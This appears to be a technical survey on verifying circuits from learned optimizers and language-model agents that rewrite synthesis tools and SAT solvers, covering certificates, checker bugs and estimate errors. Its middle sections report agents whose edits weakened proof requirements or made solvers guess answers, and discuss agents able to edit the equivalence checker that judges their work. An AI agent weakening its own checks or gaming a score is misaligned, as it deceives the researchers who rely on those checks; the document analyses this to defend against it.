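The multipliers from RL-MUL, ArithTree, DOMAC and AC-Refiner should be well suited to algebraic checking before synthesis. They consist mostly of full adders and half adders, and the equation 2c + s = x + y + z holds however irregularly the optimizer connects them. AC-Refiner's proofs support this. Multiply-accumulate units, which these optimizers also target, can be checked algebraically too, since Arisca accepts any specification made of additions and multiplications. It verified a 63-by-65-bit multiplier with a 128-bit addend in 2.4 seconds and a dot product of 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers in 0.3 seconds.

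ReVEAL would probably work poorly on a learned compressor tree after synthesis, because its library contains only standard architectures. But the code that the optimizer outputs before synthesis has the structure needed for an algebraic proof. One could prove this code correct with algebra and then compare it with the final gates using a SAT-based checker, without needing ReVEAL's neural network.

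The papers on ReVEAL, TalisMan2.0 and Arisca don't test this approach or include any multipliers from learned optimizers. Their test circuits come from generators of known architectures, and some were then optimized with ABC. They also don't test circuits after translation into factory cells, the form in which researchers usually measure the area and delay of learned multipliers. The run times above are therefore only a rough guide to how long it would take to check learned multipliers this way.

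Hofstadler and colleagues also tested only correct multipliers, while an optimizer may propose many wrong ones. In a wrong circuit, some terms fail to cancel, so the polynomial may grow very large before the program finds a counterexample. Simulating each circuit on some random inputs first would remove most of the wrong candidates with little computation.

Designs rewritten by language models are less predictable. RTLScout's developers checked two benchmark designs with 32-bit multipliers only by simulation. Algebraic checkers regularly handle 64-bit multipliers, so the width shouldn't be an obstacle for them, but any logic other than addition or multiplication could be. Floating-point multipliers contain such logic because they must round results and handle special values. A 32-bit version of RTLScout's floating-point multiplier would have too many possible inputs for exhaustive simulation,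 and its rounding wouldn't fit the formulas that Arisca accepts. One could still check the multiplication of the fractions with algebra and the rest with a SAT solver, provided the language model kept the two parts separate.

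## Language models that rewrite the synthesis tool itself

A language model can also rewrite the program that optimizes circuits. A good edit improves every circuit the program processes later, but a mistake can break many of them, including circuits that nobody has designed yet.

### Proving the program or checking its outputs

One way to guard against bad edits is to prove that the program preserves the function of every circuit, as Temel did for code that rewrites multiplier formulas. The other is to check that each circuit the program produces is equivalent to the one it received.

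Compilers, which translate source code into a lower-level language, pose the same choice. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman argued for checking each translation instead of proving the compiler correct. Such a proof is extremely laborious and must be redone after even a minor revision, so it tends to freeze the compiler's design. Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues add in *VOC* (2003) that optimizing compilers are too large to verify like other programs, and that their makers may keep the code secret. Translation validation avoids these problems because it needs only the compiler's input and output.

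Pnueli and colleagues split the check between two programs. An analyzer compares the source with the translation and produces either a detailed proof that they agree or a counterexample. A separate proof checker then examines the proof and gives the final verdict. They kept this checker so simple that a person could almost verify it by reading it.

The check needs an exact definition of a correct translation. In one example, the source program reads a number and counts down to 1 before reading the next, so the inputs 3 and 5 give 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The C translation takes several steps to produce each number, and its intermediate values have no counterpart in the source, so the analyzer compares the two programs only at one point in each round of the C program's loop. Combinational circuits are simpler to compare because both versions are functions of the same input bits.

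### How agents rewrite ABC

In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Cunxi Yu and Haoxing Ren of NVIDIA let language models edit the synthesis program ABC. Their copy has more than 1.2 million lines of C in over 4,000 files. Proving a program of this size correct would be a huge project, and the agents' first edit would invalidate the proof. Yu and Ren therefore check the circuits that each new version produces.

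Before the editing began, an agent surveyed open-source research code and chose extensions to build into ABC, including FlowTune, the bandit method for ordering passes. Three coding agents then worked in separate directories so that their edits wouldn't conflict. One worked on ordering passes, one on the passes that shrink the and-inverter graph, and one on mapping to factory cells. A planning agent decided which part to change next. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

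Each cycle has the following steps:

1. The planning agent studies the earlier results and picks a part of ABC and a strategy.
2. The coding agent for that part edits its files.
3. The system compiles the program and returns any error messages to the coding agent, which tries again until the program compiles.
4. The new version optimizes all the benchmark circuits, and an equivalence check compares each result with the original circuit. A single counterexample ends the cycle, and the planning agent gets the information for its next attempt.
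5. Only now does the system measure area and delay, using eight different synthesis recipes.
6. If the results are better, the system adopts the new code. If they are worse, it restores the old code for that part.

Some of the benchmarks contain registers. The edits don't add or move registers, so the check only has to compare the combinational logic that feeds each one.

Yu and Ren run the equivalence check before the measurements because a wrong rewriting rule can look like an improvement. For example, a rule that replaced every XOR with an OR would shrink every adder in the benchmarks. Without the check, the system would adopt the rule and build further edits on it.

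Code rewritten by a language model can produce wrong results, as happened in *MappingEvolve* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to rewrite the cell-mapping code in the mockturtle library. In a comparison experiment, *MappingEvolve* ran a simple evolutionary search separately on three parts of the code. Only one of the three runs improved the score, and its version of the code produced wrong results for one of the 11 test circuits.

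### Where the 8.3 per cent comes from

Yu and Ren compare all versions with an integrated baseline, which is ABC with the chosen extensions but without the agents' later edits. The table shows the average quality score, where lower is better:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ABC, without the extensions | 1.21 |
| Integrated baseline | 1.000 |
| Agents rewrote the cell mapping | 0.988 |
| Agents rewrote the pass ordering | 0.962 |
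| Agents rewrote the graph optimization | 0.957 |
| Graph optimization and cell mapping | 0.942 |
| Pass ordering and cell mapping | 0.939 |
| Pass ordering and graph optimization | 0.924 |
| All three | 0.917 |

Together, the three rewritten parts lower the score by 8.3 per cent and the area-delay product by about the same amount. Their separate gains add up to 9.3 percentage points, so the gains overlap only slightly, and cell mapping contributes the least.

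The final version's score is 24 per cent lower than ordinary ABC's. But about 70 per cent of that drop comes from the extensions, which consist largely of already published methods. The agents' own edits were mostly refinements, such as better thresholds and scoring formulas that account for circuit depth. Their attempts at entirely new algorithms more often failed to compile, crashed or produced wrong circuits.

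The language models cost about $2,400 in total, of which around $1,400 went on the initial study of the code. Each cycle cost another $60 to $80 and took two to three hours on 87 machines. The $2,400 doesn't include that computing time.

The 8.3 per cent may overstate the benefit for other circuits, since Yu and Ren report results only on circuits that the agents had been optimizing for. Fu and colleagues evolved their mapping code on one benchmark suite and tested it on 20 circuits from another. The version written with GPT-5 produced circuits that were 10 per cent smaller on average than those from ABC's own mapping command, though 4 per cent slower. All the resulting netlists passed an equivalence check.

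### The next circuit

The checks prove only that a particular version of ABC handled the benchmark circuits correctly, so another circuit may still trigger an error that none of the benchmarks did.

Suppose an agent speeds up a pass by treating a signal as constant if it never changes in 10,000 random simulations. This shortcut may give correct results on every benchmark. But a new circuit may contain a signal that is almost always 0, such as an alarm that should go off only when 30 independent conditions hold. The pass would almost certainly replace that signal with a constant 0, so the alarm would never go off.

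Anyone who uses the rewritten ABC therefore has to keep checking its outputs, as translation validation requires. This is sensible with ordinary synthesis programs too, since people also write faulty passes, like those that Tang and colleagues had to fix in mockturtle. If a check finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the user can go back to the original circuit or to an unmodified version of ABC.

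### A checker inside the program under revision

A weakness of the equivalence check in this system is that Yu and Ren ran it with ABC's `cec` and `dsat` commands, which are part of the code base the agents were editing. They don't say whether they used the edited version or an untouched copy.

In ABC's public source code, *abcVerify.c* (Mishchenko, 2005) contains the routines that build the miter, start the proof and print the result. The file is in src/base/abci, the directory Yu and Ren assigned to the graph optimization agent. Their customized copy of ABC may be organized differently, but if it follows the public version, that agent had permission to edit the equivalence checker.

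An agent could weaken the check without editing this file by changing code that the optimizer and the checker share, such as the code that merges identical gates. Suppose a faulty edit makes that code ignore inverters, so that it treats a AND b and a AND NOT b as the same gate. The optimizer would then replace one with the other and produce a wrong circuit. The checker would merge the same two gates when it builds the miter, find no difference, and report that the circuits are equivalent.

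Mishchenko guards against false counterexamples by simulating each one and printing an error if the miter doesn't output 1. No similar test exists for a false report of equivalence, which is the more dangerous mistake here.

His routines can also return "undecided" for two circuits when the solver reaches its limits. Yu and Ren reject a version if the check finds any mismatch, but they don't explain how they treat undecided cases. Their benchmarks include the EPFL suite, which has a multiplier with about 24,600 gates, and checks of large multipliers often end without an answer. If the system counts only counterexamples as failures, it could accept a wrong circuit after an undecided check.

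Nothing in the results suggests that an agent disabled the check. The rewritten tool reduces gate counts by 3 to 8 per cent on arithmetic-heavy circuits, which is a plausible gain from better optimization. But a subtle error in shared code could produce results that look just as plausible.

This would be easy to rule out by compiling the checker from the original source code before the first cycle and storing it where the agents can't change it. This copy would read the original circuit and the optimized netlist from files, so it would share no code with the edited program. It would also need its own copies of the benchmark circuits, which serve as the reference.

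Fu and colleagues needed almost no extra work to keep the checker separate from the code being edited, because their language models edit mockturtle and a different program, ABC, checks the results. Xiong and colleagues' Meta-RTL, described above, also prevents the models from modifying its checker.

### SAT solvers that have to prove their answers

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar system, SATLUTION, to rewrite SAT solvers. SAT solvers suit this method because, as with Green and colleagues' generated solvers, each answer can come with a solution or a proof certificate. In Pnueli and colleagues' scheme, the rewritten solver would be the analyzer, and the program that reads the certificates would be the simple proof checker.

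The agents started from five solvers that had competed in the 2024 SAT Competition. Each new version had to pass two stages of checks:

1. The solver has to compile and then answer 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer.
2. It then runs on a larger set of formulas with known answers. The system verifies every solution by inserting it into the formula, and an external program checks every proof that no solution exists.

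Solvers that passed ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, spread over 800 machines. The results of each cycle guided the next, and the process ran for 70 cycles. Yu and colleagues held back the competition's official score until after cycle 33 to keep the agents from finding tricks that improved the score without making the solver better in general.

Eleven versions crashed on some of the formulas, four failed a test of their answers or proofs, and nine were clearly slower than before. An early trial without a fixed set of rules had gone much worse, with seven versions failing and eight becoming significantly slower in 20 cycles. Some edits made the solver stop early and guess that a formula had a solution, and others accidentally weakened the requirement to write proofs. Agents can damage a safeguard while only trying to make a program faster, which is a good reason to keep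 the checker outside the code they edit.

People did a substantial part of the work. Yu and colleagues wrote the verification program before the agents began. Without it, they had discovered errors only after a full benchmark run, which wasted at least an hour and a half each time. The agents also had trouble when they ran fully automatically, mainly with wrong answers and memory errors, so the researchers stepped in. In the later cycles, the researchers also suggested the larger ideas and left the programming to the agents.

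### Results, and which answers were certified

Yu and colleagues then ran the solvers on the formulas from the 2025 competition, which the agents had not used. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344 of them within 5,000 seconds per formula. The competition's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The language models cost $1,938. The 90,000 processor hours would have cost another $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices.

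Yu and colleagues obtained all these counts on their own machines. In the official results, the winner solved 327 formulas and the runner-up 321. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between their counts and the official ones to hardware, so the evolved solvers would probably have solved fewer formulas in the official competition too.

The official rules are also stricter about evidence. In 2025, main-track solvers had to provide certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page. Under a similar rule in 2024, a formula counted as unsolved if the proof checker ran out of time, and a wrong solution or proof disqualified the solver (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *SAT Competition 2024*, 2024).

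Yu and colleagues certified the answers in the second stage of checks. For the full benchmark runs, they compared the answers with known results and report that no version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer. They don't mention checking the certificates from the 2025 comparison. All 347 answers therefore appear to be correct, but fewer may have a checked certificate.

In 2026, the SAT Competition introduced separate categories for solvers that AI had written or tuned. These solvers follow the same rules as the others, including the requirement to provide certificates in the main track, but can't win the regular prizes.

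Checking every proof can slow a solver down. At the 2026 competition, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology also entered a version of their parallel solver Mallob that checks its proofs while it runs. KIT (2026) reports that this version did significantly worse than their main entry but that its results deserve extremely high confidence. The checking explains only part of the gap, because the version also used a different underlying solver.

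Certificates let an equivalence checker use a solver written by agents. When the solver concludes that a miter can never output 1, it writes a certificate, and a separate program checks the certificate before anyone accepts the circuit. If the agents introduced a bug that makes the solver miss a counterexample, no valid certificate exists, so the separate program rejects whatever the solver wrote.

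## Errors in the checker and proofs that can be checked again

An equivalence checker is itself a program, and its verdict can be wrong. For the word "equivalent" to guarantee anything about the finished chip, four things have to be right:

1. The reference circuit has the function that the designers want.
2. The checker reads both circuits correctly and translates them into the right formula.
3. The solver is right that the formula has no solution.
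4. The later steps, such as mapping to factory cells, placing the gates and routing the wires, don't change the function.

### Bugs in synthesis tools

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* (Herklotz and Wickerson, 2020) describes tests of synthesis programs for FPGAs, chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. The testing tool, Verismith, generates random Verilog code, runs a synthesis program on it, and checks whether the resulting netlist is equivalent to the code. If the two differ, Verismith reduces the code to a few lines that still trigger the bug.

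In 18,000 processor hours, Verismith found 11 bugs that were then reported. Seven of the bugs, four in the open-source program Yosys and three in Xilinx's Vivado, produced wrong netlists. Three more made one of these programs crash. The last was in a simulator that Verismith used to confirm counterexamples.

One of the Yosys bugs involved signal widths. The code shifts 1 to the right by w × 6 places, where w and the product both have three bits. For w = 4 the product is 24, or 011000 in binary, but only the last three bits (000) count, so the correct circuit doesn't shift and outputs 1. Yosys kept all six bits, shifted by 24 places and output 0.

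| Program | Random designs | Wrong netlists |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 27.1% |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 2.3% |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 2.4% |
| XST 14.7 (Xilinx) | 47,992 | 1.1% |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 (Intel) | 80,300 | 0% |

These percentages overstate the danger for ordinary designs because random code is much stranger than what engineers write, and one bug can account for thousands of failures. Updating the tool doesn't reliably reduce failures, since Vivado 2017.4 failed on more of the same test designs than the 2016 versions did.

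A later tool, VERMEI, modifies existing designs by changing only logic that appears inactive, so all the variants should behave alike. According to *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025), its developers reported 15 bugs in five months, and the vendors confirmed 9 as new.

An equivalence check after synthesis would catch many such errors, but Herklotz and Wickerson write that engineers often skip it or do it late because of time pressure. Even formally verified hardware can depend on the synthesis tool. For example, the correctness proof of the Silver processor assumes that the software turning its Verilog code into an FPGA configuration has no bugs.

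### Wrong verdicts from checkers and solvers

In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues (2024) tested commercial equivalence checkers that compare hardware with a specification in SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. Chip companies rely on such checkers when they approve a design for manufacture. The group's tool, Equifuzz, generates complicated SystemC code known to be equivalent to a trivial circuit. The group found seven bugs that made a checker wrongly report equivalence and five that made one fail to prove a true equivalence.

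Bug counts like these are a poor measure of how many bugs remain. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the number found also depends on how reliable the program was and how much random testing it had already undergone.

SAT solvers have made the same kind of mistake. The rules of an early SAT competition, *Checking results and outputs*, called a solver buggy if it answered "unsatisfiable" for a formula that had a known solution or that another solver had satisfied. If nobody found a solution, a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer could go unnoticed. More recently, some solvers rewritten by SATLUTION's agents failed tests of their answers or proofs.

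Shared code can hide a bug in Verismith too, as in the rewritten ABC. Verismith uses Yosys to prepare both circuits for the equivalence check, so Yosys may misread the reference the same way it did during synthesis. Herklotz and Wickerson suggest comparing Yosys's netlist with one from a different synthesis program. Yosys then reads only two simple netlists, which are less likely to trigger the bug.

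### Why an optimizer is more likely to hit a bug

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a million incorrect circuits. An engineer who submits 20 incorrect versions has a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting one accepted. An optimizer that submits five million would get about five accepted on average, and the chance of it getting none accepted is less than 1 per cent.

Selecting for small circuits makes bugs in the checker more harmful, because a wrong circuit that passes the check can be smaller than any correct one. The optimizer then keeps it as the best design so far and derives new candidates from it, which may trigger the same bug. Rewarding small circuits is enough to cause this, even if the optimizer isn't designed to find bugs in the checker.

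A bug in a checker affects only circuits with the pattern that triggers it, so a search that never produces that pattern is safe. But learned optimizers tend to produce circuits that engineers wouldn't draw, and the developers of a checker probably test it mostly on ordinary ones. None of the papers on circuit optimizers discussed above reports a false acceptance, but without a second, independent check, the researchers would have had little chance of noticing one.

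### A certificate for a small miter

Proof certificates, which a separate program checks, protect against errors in the solver. Here is a complete one for a very small miter.

Take the reference f = x AND y. The candidate computes h = NOT x OR NOT y and outputs NOT h. The two outputs differ exactly when f and h are equal, so the miter consists of these clauses:

```
1   (¬f ∨ x)            f = x AND y
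2   (¬f ∨ y)
3   (f ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y)
4   (h ∨ x)             h = NOT x OR NOT y
5   (h ∨ y)
6   (¬h ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y)
7   (¬f ∨ h)            f and h are equal
8   (f ∨ ¬h)
```

The certificate adds two clauses:

```
9   (¬f)                using 1, 2, 7, 6
10  ()                  using 9, 8, 4, 5, 3
```

To check clause 9, the program assumes the opposite, f = 1. Clauses 1, 2 and 7 then force x, y and h to be 1, which violates clause 6. So f must be 0, and the program adds clause 9 to the list. With f = 0, clause 8 forces h = 0, and clauses 4 and 5 force x = 1 and y = 1, which violates clause 3. This confirms clause 10, the empty clause, which means that the formula has no solution and the circuits are equivalent.

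Suppose the candidate lacks the inverter on y, but a buggy solver still writes the same certificate. Clause 6 becomes (¬h ∨ ¬x ∨ y), which holds when x, y and h are all 1. The program finds no contradiction at clause 9, so it rejects the certificate.

### DRAT, LRAT and verified proof checkers

The most common format, DRAT, lists new clauses in the order the solver derived them. It also records which clauses the solver deleted, so the checker can keep its list short. Some DRAT steps add a clause that doesn't follow from the others but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A solver can use such steps to define a new variable, for example.

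A DRAT certificate doesn't include the "using" lists from the example, so the checker has to find the relevant clauses itself. The search is slow and requires complicated software. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, which adds these lists as hints, so the checker only has to follow them.

Heule, Hunt and colleagues point out in *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs* that proof checkers can have bugs too. They therefore use a checker that is itself formally proved correct. A short program that follows hints is far easier to prove correct than a SAT solver. In *The GRAT Tool Chain*, a fast, complicated program adds the hints, and a simple, verified program checks the result. A mistake in the hints can only make the checker reject the proof.

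Cruz-Filipe and colleagues verified one LRAT checker in the theorem prover Coq and another in ACL2. The ACL2 version was almost as fast as DRAT-trim, the standard unverified checker, and sometimes faster. By 2023, participants in the SAT Competition could choose among several verified checkers.

The solver and the checker must also interpret the certificate the same way. In *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, Altmanninger (2020) found that many proofs from a recent SAT competition violated the DRAT standard. The solvers had recorded deletions that were not meant to be carried out, and the usual checkers ignored these deletions.

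### Proof size and checking time

Certificates can be very large. At the 2014 SAT Competition, a few runs produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes, the local storage limit, according to the competition's *Certified UNSAT* page. *Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting* (Chen, 2016) reports that two years later, the organizers' checker could not verify some proofs within 20,000 seconds.

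Proof checking has since become faster, partly because the solver CaDiCaL can now write LRAT directly. *Happy Ending* (2024), which used SAT solving to prove a theorem in geometry, passed CaDiCaL's proof straight to a verified checker while the solver was still running. This added little time and avoided storing large files. The slides *Efficient Certificate Checking* report that writing LRAT directly slows the solver only slightly and that checking the proof now takes less time than finding it.

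### Certificates for multipliers

Algebraic proofs have their own format, the Practical Algebraic Calculus (PAC). Each step combines earlier polynomials into a new one, and the checker repeats the calculation. For a half adder, the certificate starts from two polynomials that are 0 if the gates work correctly:

```
1   c − xy
2   s − x − y + 2xy
3   2c + s − x − y      2 × line 1 + line 2
```

Line 3 must then also be 0, so 2c + s = x + y. Purely algebraic certificates for large multipliers can be very long. Kaufmann and Saccomani cite earlier work with certificates of up to 365 gigabytes for 64-bit multipliers.

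Methods that combine algebra with a SAT solver avoid the worst of this, but they produce two kinds of certificate. AMulet2, for example, replaces the final adder and writes an LRAT certificate for the replacement and a PAC certificate for the simplified multiplier. Kaufmann and Saccomani point out that the multiplier can be wrong even if both certificates are valid. The proof checkers get their clauses and polynomials from AMulet2, so if AMulet2 misreads the circuit, they verify a valid proof about a different circuit. AMulet2's original check also compared only the two adders. It didn't prove that the rest of the multiplier was unchanged or that the new adder was connected in the same way.

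Kaufmann and Saccomani close these gaps with the theorem prover Lean. Lean reads the circuit file itself, works out the polynomials and clauses, and checks both certificates against them. The result is a single theorem that the circuit in the file multiplies correctly. The proof needs only one guarantee about the clauses, that any input on which the circuits differ would give a solution. If the clauses have no solution, the circuits therefore agree on every input.

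They applied this method to AMulet2 and to the equation-guessing program TalisMan2. With either program, Lean certified all 192 of their 64-bit multipliers:

| | AMulet2 | TalisMan2 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts proved by SAT | at most one adder replacement per multiplier | 62 to 16,997 equations per multiplier |
| Extra time to write the certificates (median) | 0.5 s | 8.6 s |
| Lean's checking time relative to the run that wrote the certificates (median) | 13 times | about the same |
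| Longest check in Lean | 396 s | 359 s |

One still has to trust Lean's small core, the program that reads the circuit file, and the list of which inputs belong to which number. One also has to trust Lean's compiler, because the core alone is far too slow for the calculation. The core took 6.1 seconds to check the algebraic certificate of a 1-bit multiplier and ran out of memory at 2 bits.

### What a certificate leaves open

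An ordinary LRAT certificate proves only that a particular list of clauses has no solution, not that the clauses describe the right circuits. If Equifuzz's seven false claims of equivalence came from misreading SystemC, a certificate from the solver would not have exposed them.

Kaufmann and Saccomani's method also covers the translation, but only from an and-inverter graph onward. If a synthesis program produced that graph from Verilog, that step needs its own check, and so does every later change to the netlist.

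No certificate can show that the reference matches what the designers wanted. The risk of an error in the reference is small for an integer multiplier, which the formula A × B fully specifies, and larger for a floating-point unit.

### Which equivalence checkers write certificates

For combinational circuits, one can already get a certificate by giving the whole miter to a SAT solver that writes proofs, such as CaDiCaL or Kissat. Kissat did well on ordinary logic in the comparisons above. An optimizer could use a fast checker that produces no certificates during the search and require a certificate only for the designs it reports.

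Circuits with registers are harder to certify. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, know of no dedicated equivalence checker for them that writes certificates, apart from their own. ABC's `dprove` command doesn't write certificates. A complete one would have to cover its internal circuit rewriting and all the proof methods it combines, which Seufert and Scholl consider difficult and perhaps infeasible at present.

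Seufert and Scholl's equivalence checker looks for an inductive invariant, a condition on the registers of both circuits that holds at the start, remains true after every clock tick, and implies that the outputs agree. A separate program, Certifaiger, checks these three facts. If the equivalence checker has moved registers to simplify the problem, it converts the invariant back to fit the original circuits, so the check doesn't rely on the simplification being correct. Seufert and Scholl report that Certifaiger needed less than 10 seconds for all but three of the certificates, and about 450 seconds for the slowest. Their equivalence checker is competitive with `dprove`, and each solved some problems that the other could not.

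Little is publicly known about whether commercial equivalence checkers can produce certificates. Without a certificate, a customer can run a second checker from another vendor, but this helps only if the two checkers don't share a bug.

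## What equivalence leaves unproved: area, delay, power and leakage

Even a certified proof of equivalence covers only a circuit's function, and equivalent circuits can differ greatly in area, delay and power. In *GRADE-RTL* (2026), two language models each wrote a version of the same controller. Both versions passed the functional check and met the clock speed with the same time to spare, but one had an area of 4,329 square micrometres, while the other had an area of 27,382 and used nine times as much power.

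Nobody manufactures a chip for every candidate circuit, so an optimizer relies on estimates of area, delay, power and leakage. Equivalence checking verifies a circuit's function but does not prove that these estimates are accurate.

### How a search exploits a bad estimate

The fastest way to estimate a circuit's area and delay is to count the gates and levels in its and-inverter graph. A slower way is to map the graph to standard cells and add up their areas and delays. The slowest also involves placing the cells on the chip and routing the wires, which add their own delays.

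These estimates can rank the same designs differently. *ML-based AIG Timing Prediction to Enhance Logic Optimization* (2024) compares many graphs for one multiplier and finds a correlation of only 0.74 between the number of levels and the delay after mapping. One graph had fewer levels than the graph of the fastest circuit but more than 1.5 times the delay.

A search makes errors in estimated delay more harmful because it keeps the designs with the best scores. Suppose 1,000 equivalent circuits all have a true delay of 1 nanosecond, and the estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The circuit with the lowest estimate will then appear to take about 0.90 nanoseconds, although it is no faster than the others. Systematic errors are worse, because if a formula always underestimates the delay of a certain structure, a learning program will use that structure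 more and more.

### PrefixRL with and without synthesis

Roy and colleagues measured the effect of a systematic error. They trained additional PrefixRL agents for 32-bit adders, which received their rewards from a simple formula instead of a synthesis tool. The formula came from the earlier work on simulated annealing:

area = number of nodes

delay of a node = 1 + 0.5 × (number of nodes it feeds)

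By this formula, the new adders beat the regular designs, the adders found by the exhaustive search with hand-written rules, and all the published adders found by simulated annealing. At the lowest delay, they had 11.7 per cent less area than the simulated-annealing adders.

Roy and colleagues then turned the graphs into gates and ran the synthesis tool OpenPhySyn on them at 40 target delays. After synthesis, Sklansky's 1960 design and the adders from the exhaustive search reached lower delays with less area than the formula-trained and annealed adders. The adders from agents trained with synthesis in the loop performed best.

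According to Roy and colleagues, the formula-trained adders responded poorly to the tool's optimizations. The formula's treatment of heavily loaded nodes probably explains part of this. One node in Sklansky's adder feeds 16 others, so its delay by the formula is 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 9. But a synthesis tool can insert four buffers that each feed four of the 16 nodes. Even if a buffer were as slow as a node, the delay would fall to

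(1 + 0.5 × 4) + (1 + 0.5 × 4) = 6.

An agent that learns from the formula has a strong incentive to avoid such nodes, although the tool can repair much of the problem.

Training with synthesis in the loop reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, since the tool and cell library used in training may differ from a chip company's. In the 8-nanometre test described earlier, the adders lost their lead at the tightest delay target. The reward also left out power, because simulating it would have taken too much computing time, so an agent could increase an adder's power use without penalty.

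### Savings that shrink in later steps

Yingjie Li, Cunxi Yu and colleagues (2023), in *DAG-aware Synthesis Orchestration*, followed the same circuits through several design steps. Their version of ABC chooses the best of three rewriting methods at each node of the graph. The table shows how its results differ from those of a standard recipe:

| Circuit | Nodes in the graph | Area after mapping | Area after routing |
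|---|---|---|---|
| b17_1 | −6.7% | −4.3% | −3.2% |
| b21 | −6.2% | −3.4% | −2.7% |
| s38584 | −3.9% | −1.2% | −2.1% |
| s35932 | −4.8% | +0.03% | +0.06% |

Most of the savings shrink but do not disappear. The last circuit's graph has 4.8 per cent fewer nodes, but its chip area is very slightly larger.

A stronger synthesis tool can also make an optimizer's work redundant. In *CktEvo*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 11 complete hardware designs, and accepted only edits that a commercial equivalence checker approved. With the open-source synthesis program Yosys, the best model reduced the area-delay product by 10.5 per cent on average. Repeating the search with a commercial synthesis tool gave a reduction of only 1.8 per cent, and three designs didn't improve.

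The largest speed gain, on a hardware security module, disappeared with the commercial tool. The edits reduced the module's delay from 11.61 to 7.55 nanoseconds with Yosys, but with the commercial tool the delay was 2.88 nanoseconds both before and after the edits. Shi and colleagues explain that the commercial tool often turned the original and the rewritten code into the same netlist. Similarly, AlphaEvolve removed bits from Google's TPU, but later synthesis tools made the same saving.

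Some gains carry over, as Zuo and colleagues found when they compared their adders with a commercial tool's, but many other results have not been tested this way. For example, Arnold and colleagues' figures for RTLScout describe mapped circuits before placement and routing, in a research cell library that models a 7-nanometre process. Their designs might rank differently in a real factory process.

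### Why a bad estimate rarely causes wrong answers

Engineers usually catch an optimistic estimate before manufacture, because they have to place, route and time the whole chip anyway. If an adder turns out too slow, they can choose another or lower the clock speed. They lose some performance and the effort that went into the search, but the adder still adds correctly.

A pessimistic estimate is harder to notice. The search discards a good design, and nobody measures it again.

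Delay can affect correctness if the final timing analysis is wrong too. Suppose a 4-bit adder receives 1111 and 0001. Its sum bits are 1110 before any carry propagates, then settle to 0000 with a carry of 1. A register that reads the outputs too early may store 14 instead of 16. The equivalence proof is still valid, because it describes only the settled outputs.

Static timing analysis is the usual protection. It adds up the delays along every path through the logic and compares the longest total with the time between clock ticks. Engineers repeat the analysis for different temperatures, supply voltages and manufacturing variations, and leave a safety margin.

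### Thompson's evolved circuit

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used an evolutionary search without these restrictions to configure part of an FPGA. The circuit had to output a constant high voltage for one of two tones, at about 1 and 10 kilohertz, and a constant low voltage for the other.

It had 100 logic cells, no clock and no external components for measuring time. This made the task difficult, since a signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one period of the slower tone lasts about a millisecond.

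The search started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. Thompson loaded every candidate onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones and measured the average output voltage. The better candidates had more offspring, which the program produced by recombining and mutating their bits. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit separated the tones without visible errors. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

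To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many cells as possible constant without harming the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse, severely in one case. He suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

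In a logical model, a cell without a path to the output can't affect the result. A synthesis program would delete it, and the circuit would still pass an equivalence check.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked throughout the temperature range of the search, about 10 °C, but began to make errors when Thompson heated or cooled the chip beyond that range. When he moved the best configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He didn't try a second chip, but he expected that differences between chips could cause the same problem.

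The circuits in the earlier sections differ from Thompson's in two ways. First, they follow a synchronous design style, in which combinational logic has no loops and registers store its outputs only at clock ticks. If the timing analysis is right, the outputs have settled by then, and their values depend only on the logical functions of the gates. Thompson's circuit had loops and no clock, so there was no set time by which its outputs had to settle. He left out these restrictions so that evolution could use everything the silicon could do.

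Second, Thompson scored his candidates on real silicon, so the search could favour circuits that used physical effects nobody had modelled. PrefixRL and the other optimizers score candidates with software, so they can exploit errors in that software but not effects that it leaves out. Those effects can still harm their circuits. For example, signals in neighbouring wires can disturb each other, and engineers check for this separately.

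### Power use that reveals a secret key

Timing analysis ensures that the right values reach the registers, but an attacker may be interested in what the circuit does before then. A chip's power use depends on the data it processes. In a power side-channel attack, the attacker measures the power while the chip encrypts many messages. For each guess at part of the secret key, the attacker calculates the internal values it would produce. The guess that best matches the measurements is probably right.

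Masking protects against this by splitting every secret bit a into two shares, a₁ and a₂, with a = a₁ XOR a₂. The chip generates one share at random, so neither share on its own reveals anything about a. The circuit must then compute with the shares without combining them.

For an AND gate with the secret inputs a and b, one standard solution uses an extra random bit r:

```
c1 = a1b1 XOR r
c2 = ((r XOR a1b2) XOR a2b1) XOR a2b2
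```

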